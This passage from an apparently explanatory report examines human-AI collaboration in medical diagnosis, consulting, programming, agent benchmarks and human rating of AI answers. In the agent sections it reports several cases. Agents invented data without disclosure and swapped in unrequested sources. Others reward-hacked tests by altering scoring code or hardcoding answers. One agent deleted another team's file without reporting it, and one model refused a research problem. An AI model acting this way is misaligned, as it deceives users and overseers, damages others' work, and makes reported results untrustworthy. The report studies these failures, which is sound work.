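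1. *From the person to the model.* The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below the 95% they achieved with the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message left out necessary details. In only seven of those did the person add more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.
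2. *From the model back to the person.* Even when a relevant condition came up, about half of the people at most included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The people listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the list at random.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

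The researchers then replaced the human participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real people did, so a company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients will overestimate how well it works. All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to know more medicine but doubt that this alone would close the gap, because a model also has to ask about symptoms the patient doesn't think to mention, as a doctor does.

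### Augmentation and synergy in the four designs

In none of the trials did a person working directly with AI clearly do better than the AI alone. Most of them found augmentation.

| Trial | AI system and date | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | 74% | 92% | 76% | No clear augmentation, no synergy |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4, 2024–25 | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% | Augmentation, no sign of synergy |
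| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5, published 2026 | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | Augmentation, no synergy |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Lowest | Highest | Between the two | Augmentation, no synergy |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Chest X-ray program, published 2023 | Same as team on average | Better than most radiologists | No average gain | No augmentation on average |
| Gommers and colleagues | Transpara 1.7, 2021–22 | 5.0 cancers found per 1,000 | Not measured | 6.4 per 1,000 | Augmentation, synergy unknown |
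| Bean and colleagues | Three models, 2024 | Better than team | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Neither (naming a relevant condition) |

In the chatbot trials, AI alone was scored on cases where a doctor had already questioned and examined the patient and written down the important facts. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to argue for diagnosis without doctors. An AI system that scores 92% on a doctor's summary might do worse with a frightened patient who leaves out the most important symptom, as the British study suggests. The trials show that doctors often make a good AI diagnosis worse once the facts are on paper, but not that AI could collect those facts without a doctor.

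### Trials that planted wrong advice

Doctors in the kidney trial rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one, but other researchers have found much stronger automation bias by planting errors. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

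| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of errors that the radiologists caught. Even the most experienced radiologists caught fewer than half. They did not also grade the same scans without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of those scans they would have got wrong anyway.

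In another experiment in the review, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On scans where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers found it in a median of 71% of cases unaided, but in only 39% with AI. They appear to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that the scan was clear. In MASAI, a low risk score could have had the same effect on the one radiologist who read the scan, although the final results suggest that any such harm was smaller than the benefit.

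Training in AI does not fully protect doctors from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors who each had 20 hours of AI training, including how to judge its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, they lowered them by about 28 points on average. Every doctor in the trial had taken the training, so it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

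AI misleads doctors less often in practice than in these experiments, because between a third and a half of the suggestions in two of them were wrong or close to it, and no patient's health was at stake. The experiments still show what can happen when AI is wrong. Human advice can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

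Whether doctors lose more by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice depends largely on how often the AI is right, as it did for Anna in the worked example. GPT-5 was right so often on the kidney cases that telling doctors to be more sceptical would probably have lowered their scores. (Whether they should write down their own answer before seeing the AI's is a separate matter, which concerns methods of checking.)

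### Unaided skill after regular AI use

A doctor who checks AI output needs to be able to do the work without it, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues compared bowel examinations that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

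The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but loss of skill is only one possible cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the main objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. The average number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill should reduce both.

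Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully without the program's marks to prompt them, a habit they might correct quickly once they knew about it. To separate habit from lost skill, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a long period, then test them all without it.

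## Software and office work with AI agents

Software and office work are harder to judge than a chess game or a set of X-rays. A program can pass its tests and still be difficult to maintain, and two good business memos may recommend different things. Researchers therefore often measure something simpler, such as how long the work took, what it cost or whether it passed automatic checks.

### Consultants in 2023

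*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some Boston Consulting Group consultants could use GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 did better than those without it on most tasks, but worse on one that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Because the researchers picked this task deliberately, the experiment does not measure how often consultants would meet one like it in ordinary work. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, which users cannot reliably guess from how hard a task looks.

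How people used the AI also mattered. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 244 consultants used GPT-4 to work on a complex business problem and recommend a brand in a memo to a chief executive. The researchers judged whether the brand was correct and how persuasive the memo was. About 60% of the consultants went back and forth with GPT-4 throughout the task. Another 27% gave it the whole task and changed little or nothing in the result. The remaining 14% used it only for selected parts and kept control of the analysis.

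The consultants who kept control, whom Candelon and colleagues call centaurs (a narrower use of the word than Amodei's), were the most accurate. Some of those who went back and forth with GPT-4 asked it to check its own work, and it persuaded them by confidently defending a wrong answer. The consultants who handed over the whole job produced work close to what GPT-4 produced alone, so keeping a person in charge of the analysis probably improved accuracy on this problem. But the consultants chose how to work, and the better analysts may have preferred to keep control. The result also doesn't show that the centaurs beat consultants who had no AI.

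### Programmers in 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Across 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They nevertheless thought it was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*.

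The slowdown may have been small, since the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and it was measured in one group of experts using the tools of early 2025. The mistaken belief matters more widely, because much of what companies know about AI's effect on their staff comes from asking the staff.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

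| Programmers | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten from the original trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new participants | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up by more than the table suggests, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much. The main problem was that programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

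When programmers hold back such tasks, the trial misses the largest gains. Suppose AI would cut one task from 20 hours to 2 and another from 5 hours to 4, saving 76% of the total time. If the programmer submits only the 5-hour task, the trial records a 20% saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more participants. Some programmers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR is now considering shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks that everyone must do, and assigning each programmer to work always with AI or always without it. The last option would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but it might drive away more of those who rely on AI.

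Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. In May 2026, a survey by METR (2026) found that technical workers typically thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff estimated the smallest increase in value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the 2025 trial had been.

None of these studies can show synergy, because none tested agents alone on the same tasks. They also mostly measured speed. Some programmers told METR that their code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation they did, differed with and without AI, so the times may not be for equivalent work.

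### People, agents and mixed workflows

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford scored AI agents working alone on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, who could use any software they liked. They also gave every task to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands running on GPT-4o, and OpenHands running on Claude Sonnet 4. Automatic checks scored the work at several stages.

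The agents were much faster and cheaper than the freelancers, but succeeded less often. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower.

At those prices, an unreliable agent could still save money. A firm might try the agent first and pay a freelancer only when it failed. If a $2.39 agent failed half the time, the average cost would be about $14.80 per task. But this calculation assumes that the firm can identify the failures at no cost, and several of the agents' errors were hard to spot:

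- *Invented data.* One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning that it had done so.
- *Substituted sources.* Another had trouble extracting figures from the company reports that the user had supplied. It searched the web for reports and used those instead.
- *Misread instructions.* Agents sometimes made wrong calculations because they had assumed something the task did not ask for, such as grouping entries by date.
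- *Format and appearance.* Agents wrote code for almost everything, even design work. They often failed when they had to convert their output into ordinary documents or slides, or judge how something looked.

A reviewer who looked only at the finished spreadsheet would probably miss the invented amounts. To catch them, the reviewer would have to compare the spreadsheet with the bills, which is a large part of the original job.

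About a quarter of the freelancers' recorded work sessions involved AI tools. Freelancers who gave AI a single step, such as suggesting ideas for a logo, were 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Freelancers who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and repairing its output. The 17.7% figure comes from only about three sessions. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people who handed over whole tasks knew less about the work.

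They then divided a data analysis task between a person and the agent Manus, which had failed the task alone because it could not navigate the folders. When a person gathered the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than the person had needed alone.

The 68.7% figure compares a mixed team's speed with a person's on one task. *The New Stanford–Carnegie Study* (Losey, 2025), a lawyer's commentary on the research, misreads it as the margin by which mixed teams outperformed agents. The researchers chose a task that the agent had already failed, and they knew which step had stopped it. A manager assigning new work would have to guess which steps to give to a person.

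### What agents could do alone by late 2026

The agents that Wang and colleagues tested are now several generations old. METR tracks progress since then with a measure called the *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more of the shorter tasks and fewer of the longer ones. The time horizon does not depend on how long the model itself takes.

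In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached a time horizon of about 27 hours, more than three working days, on METR's largely software tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The 27-hour estimate is less certain than the upward trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the rate at which time horizons double by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. For the 27-hour estimate, that means a true value anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The published horizons may also be too low, since accounting for people's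 failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

Success on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained, unlike most real work. OpenAI has published figures for tasks that its own researchers gave to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

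*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal records with extrapolations from METR's data. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's. Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a different index into task lengths. Some of the tasks staff gave to agents may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. Even so, a manager should not expect an agent to finish half of all three-day assignments.

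Agents also do worse on tasks that can't be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

#### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at deciding which experiment to run next, which many people would expect to remain a human strength for longer than writing code. It used eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. In each attempt, a "researcher" designed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A separate AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours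 of the chip's time.

The researcher was either an AI model or one of 24 human experts, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much chip time each researcher needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient.

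Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay. The result excludes one of the eight problems, which the model refused to work on.

The experts still did some things better. The strongest expert began by measuring how much scores varied when the same experiment was repeated, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less protection against mistaking chance gains for real ones. Neither the models nor the experts produced any wholly new methods.

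Neither METR's tests nor *TasteVal* measured a human-AI team at this skill. METR compared models with people, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A test of synergy would need a third group, in which experts could read Opus 5.5's proposals and accept or change them. The experts might improve the model's results by insisting on repeating promising experiments, or they might waste chip time by rejecting its better ideas.

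In *TasteVal*, every expert worked in one kind of human-AI team, directing an AI agent that wrote the code. These teams worked less efficiently on the problems than Opus 5.5 did when it directed the agent in the expert's place.

### Why passing a test does not prove the work is sound

An agent can pass a test without doing the job the test is meant to check. For example, it might change the scoring program, or write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking* because the agent gets the reward, such as a high score, by a method its users did not want.

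The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

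A pass rate alone does not show such differences. Suppose two agents each pass the automatic tests on 90 of 100 tasks, but the first cheated on one of those 90 and the second on 45. Their scores are the same, although the first has 89 honest passes and the second has 45. Someone choosing between them needs to know how they got their results.

Tests can also miss damage to things they don't measure. In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have passed a test that checked only for free space.

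Cheating depends on the setting as well as the model. In *TasteVal*, an AI auditor examined every run for cheating, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand what it flagged. They found none in the final submissions of Opus 5.5 or three other leading models, but they had written the instructions and tasks to discourage it. Gray Swan's rates, or a finding of no cheating in a carefully designed experiment, may not apply to a company that gives an agent vague instructions and broad access to its systems.

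### What people still contribute

People still choose most of the goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's researchers' use of agents up to September, reports that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. People set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on the same data, adds that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day a human researcher worked. Only a very small share of the agents' output involved deciding what to do or whether to continue.

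These figures show how OpenAI divides its work, not whether agents would choose worse goals. *TasteVal* provides more direct but weak evidence. In its main experiment, researchers received both a problem and a way to score their progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half. This suggests that defining success is a useful contribution in itself, but with so few problems the fall could be due to chance.

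People also judge whether finished work suits its purpose. METR's staff did this when they rejected every AI-designed test. The freelancers in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford research did it without being told to. Two out of three made a web page that worked on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made one only for laptops. The freelancers probably knew from experience that clients would want this. Some of this human advantage may disappear when clients include such requirements in their instructions.

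Finally, people accept responsibility for the work. Losey argues that American rules of professional conduct require lawyers to supervise agents as they would junior colleagues and to answer for the result. As in medicine, this is a reason to keep a person involved whether or not that improves accuracy. If the lawyer signs without reading the work, though, the only benefit is that someone can be held responsible for it.

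#### The case that this contribution is shrinking

The human share of the work has already fallen quickly. The efficiency of the leading models in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before then, it was reasonable to think that only experts chose experiments well. The quality of the models' final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months, which suggests that the models are mainly getting faster at reaching good solutions rather than finding much better ones.

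AI also appears to be speeding up AI research as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

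Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The acceleration happened while people were directing the research, so it shows that AI makes Anthropic's staff more productive but is weak evidence of what the AI would achieve without them. Extrapolating to mid-2027 means assuming that agents will improve at setting goals and judging results as steadily as they have at writing code.

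Naam's comparison gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete reliably in real work grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's data had predicted. If this gap persists, people will have to step in often for some time, mostly on tasks with unclear instructions or results that a program can't score. Legal responsibility could stay with people for longer, because changing it depends on legislators and professional bodies changing their rules.

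## People judging AI answers with and without AI help

As AI agents do more of the work, people spend more time judging it. AI companies also depend on human judgements to train and test their models, and a rater who mistakes a bad answer for a good one may teach a model to give more bad answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge better with an AI model's help, and whether an automatic rule can pick the better answer when given one from a human and one from an AI.

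The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people in July and August 2026. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets. Some asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Others tested reasoning or knowledge of facts and cultures. For each question, three people answered without help, three others answered with one kind of help, and another three answered with a second kind. The researchers then took the most common answer in each group of three.

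Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions alone. Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the group was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either the group or Sonnet had it would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

Sonnet helped by proposing up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw the answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, so they could not simply choose the one it was most confident in.

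Gemini split each question into subtasks, answered each subtask several times, and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. When confidence was high, the rater saw a pre-filled answer and could edit it. The rater answered the remaining subtasks. Gemini then either split the unresolved ones further or combined all the answers into a final answer for the rater to review.

This was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions Gemini pre-filled 96% of subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had no blanks to fill in. Shi and colleagues did not have the budget to test both methods with both models, so they cannot tell whether a difference in results came from the method or the model.

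### More agreement with the AI, fewer catches

Groups with candidate answers scored 61.7%, less than a point below unaided groups. The small change in the total hides two larger ones. Here are the results per 1,000 questions, of which Sonnet alone got 653 right and 347 wrong:

| Right answers per 1,000 questions | Unaided groups | Groups with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Where Sonnet was right (653) | 498 | 546 |
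| Where Sonnet was wrong (347) | 127 | 71 |
| **Total** | **625** | **617** |
| Perfect choice between group and Sonnet | 780 | 724 |

With candidate answers, the groups gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right, an increase of 7.3 percentage points, and 56 fewer where it was wrong. Their catch rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so they lost nearly half of their useful corrections. Even someone who always picked the right answer when either the group or Sonnet had it would now score only about 72%.

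Gemini's subtasks had a similar effect. The catch rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while accuracy on the questions Gemini got right rose by 11.5 points. Here the gains outweighed the losses, and overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, groups with subtasks scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone and 64.6% for unaided groups. That counts as synergy by a narrow margin, although Sonnet alone scored 67.0% on the same questions.

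One conversation shows how a candidate answer can mislead raters. A chatbot told a user that someone of their demographic was statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, assuming the user was male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the chatbot said it had no information on this. The dataset labels this reply deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet offered both possible answers, with a confident reason for the wrong one and a weak reason for the right one. Two of the three raters who saw these answers chose the wrong one.

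On the questions about deception, when the candidate Sonnet favoured was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which one Sonnet favoured, so its written reasons probably persuaded them.

Subtasks could also lead people away from an answer the AI had right. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the three aided raters saw only its subtasks. Each relied on a different pre-filled fact and named a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found the right one.

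#### How far to trust the comparison

The help may not explain all of the difference between the groups. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so they describe the comparison as observational. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people made the unaided judgements of the 640 robot tasks, compared with 21 who saw candidate answers and 43 who worked through subtasks. If those 11 happened to be unusually careful, the help would look more harmful than it was.

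The raters were online workers paid $15 for a session of about an hour. Specialists might catch more errors or defer less to the AI. Real reviewers also tend to work alone, and one person is less accurate than a group of three voting together. On the cultural questions in the test set, unaided individuals scored about 60% and groups 71%.

Shi and colleagues used only datasets on which a trial model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model would leave people little to correct. Sonnet's 65.3% therefore doesn't measure how often it is right in ordinary use, where a reviewer would probably have fewer errors to catch. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Gemini 3 Flash was among the strongest models of summer 2026.

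The assistants also could not use a search engine, whereas the models answering alone could search on the factual and cultural questions. On the factual questions, groups with candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than unaided groups, and much of that gap may come from the assistant's lack of search. That cannot explain the lower scores on the robot tasks, where neither the assistants nor the models answering alone could search. Unaided groups correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for groups with candidate answers and 84.9% for groups with subtasks.

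Two mistakes in handling the data nearly changed the findings, but Shi and colleagues corrected both. An early version of the analysis included about seven unaided answers per factual question but only three from people with help, which made the unaided groups look better than they were. The program that read the answers also discarded a quarter of the unaided responses to the cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made the subtasks look much more helpful than they were.

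### Why automatic rules for choosing gained nothing

If people judge best unaided, a computer might collect their answers and the AI's separately and pick one. Shi and colleagues tried three main rules:

- take whichever answer has the higher confidence
- take the AI's answer unless its confidence falls below a set level
- predict from both confidences, using earlier questions, which answer is right

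They tested these rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

As in the worked example with Anna and Ben, a rule beats the AI only if its catches outnumber its wrongful overrides. In the disputes where either the unaided group or Sonnet was right, the group was right 45% of the time (12.7 out of 28.2). Picking the group's answer in a random one of these disputes would therefore be wrong slightly more often than right, so the rule needs some way to identify the disputes where the group is more likely to be right.

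The AI's stated confidence is only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong Sonnet answer, the right one would have the higher confidence 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini was 68%, and chance would give 50%. Agreement among the human raters was less reliable, at 64%. Rescaling can correct a model that is overconfident overall, for example by turning every "95%" into "70%", but it can't separate right and wrong answers that had the same confidence.

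A model can also repeat the same mistake every time. The researchers asked each model every question five times and used the agreement between its answers as another measure of confidence. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the group was right, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer.

An AI's low confidence does not guarantee that a person will do better, either. Shi and colleagues looked at disputes between Sonnet and groups of people on questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. The groups won 33 of these disputes on the cultural questions and Sonnet won 17. On the reasoning puzzles, Sonnet won 17 and the groups won 11. The puzzles were hard for both, so Sonnet's low confidence on them was not a reason to ask a person.

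Some rules never chose the human's answer. With Gemini, the rule that predicted which answer was right chose the AI's on every test question, so it missed all 418 available human corrections.

The average of −0.3 gives a dataset with 58 test questions the same weight as one with 1,227. When every question counts equally, choosing whichever answer was more confident, Sonnet's or the unaided group's, raised the score from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. This gain is probably real, but always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 79.1%.

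Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found much the same a few months earlier with a different model, GPT-5-mini (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). The model scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% when a rule chose between its answers and people's. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there was less to gain from combining their answers.

Xu and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the candidate answers, with two instead of three, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, but in the later experiment it fell. The results may differ because the earlier test used only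 questions where the model had low confidence, which excluded most of its confident mistakes.

### Fact-checking with evidence but no verdict

Choosing by confidence did work in a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker with a search engine each judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and a majority vote among several raters 80.6%.

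The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the same verdict. In this case, low confidence did identify sentences that people judged better. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. Using the human vote for these 280 and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts.

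Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did worse than unaided raters on those it had got wrong. Showing people search results and quotations without a verdict worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). With majority votes from people who saw this evidence, the combined score reached 91.3%.

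That beats the AI alone by 3.6 points, which is clear synergy, but the evidence may not account for all of the gain. People from the earlier rounds could take part again, and they were improving with practice. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% originally. By then, the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Combining unaided votes with the AI still gave 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to inflate it.

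The experiment suggests that people keep more of their own judgement when they see what the AI found but not what it concluded. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this next, along with asking people for their own answer before showing them any advice. The hardest test would be questions the AI gets wrong with confidence, which a rule based on the AI's confidence never sends to a person.

### A second AI model in place of the person

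A second AI model is cheaper than three raters, but it is more likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the models and unaided groups of people. Someone who always picked the better of two answers would have scored 74.9% on the test questions when choosing between the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between a model and a group of people.

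The groups were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the groups rejected 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet rejected only two that the groups accepted. Sonnet was better at recognising safe tasks, and accepted 15 that the groups wrongly rejected. On reports by an AI trading agent, the groups correctly identified 31 honest messages that Sonnet called deceptive.

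Other tests found that AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, especially when they came from the same company. When more accurate models were wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote of the models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

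High confidence doesn't rule out these shared mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence on difficult science questions. The sample was only 46 questions, too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, agreement from a second chatbot should count as less than a full second opinion.

### Judging research proposals

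Unlike the questions so far, the question of which of two research proposals is better usually has no reference answer. People still appeared to judge this better than AI in August 2026. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers in the field, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

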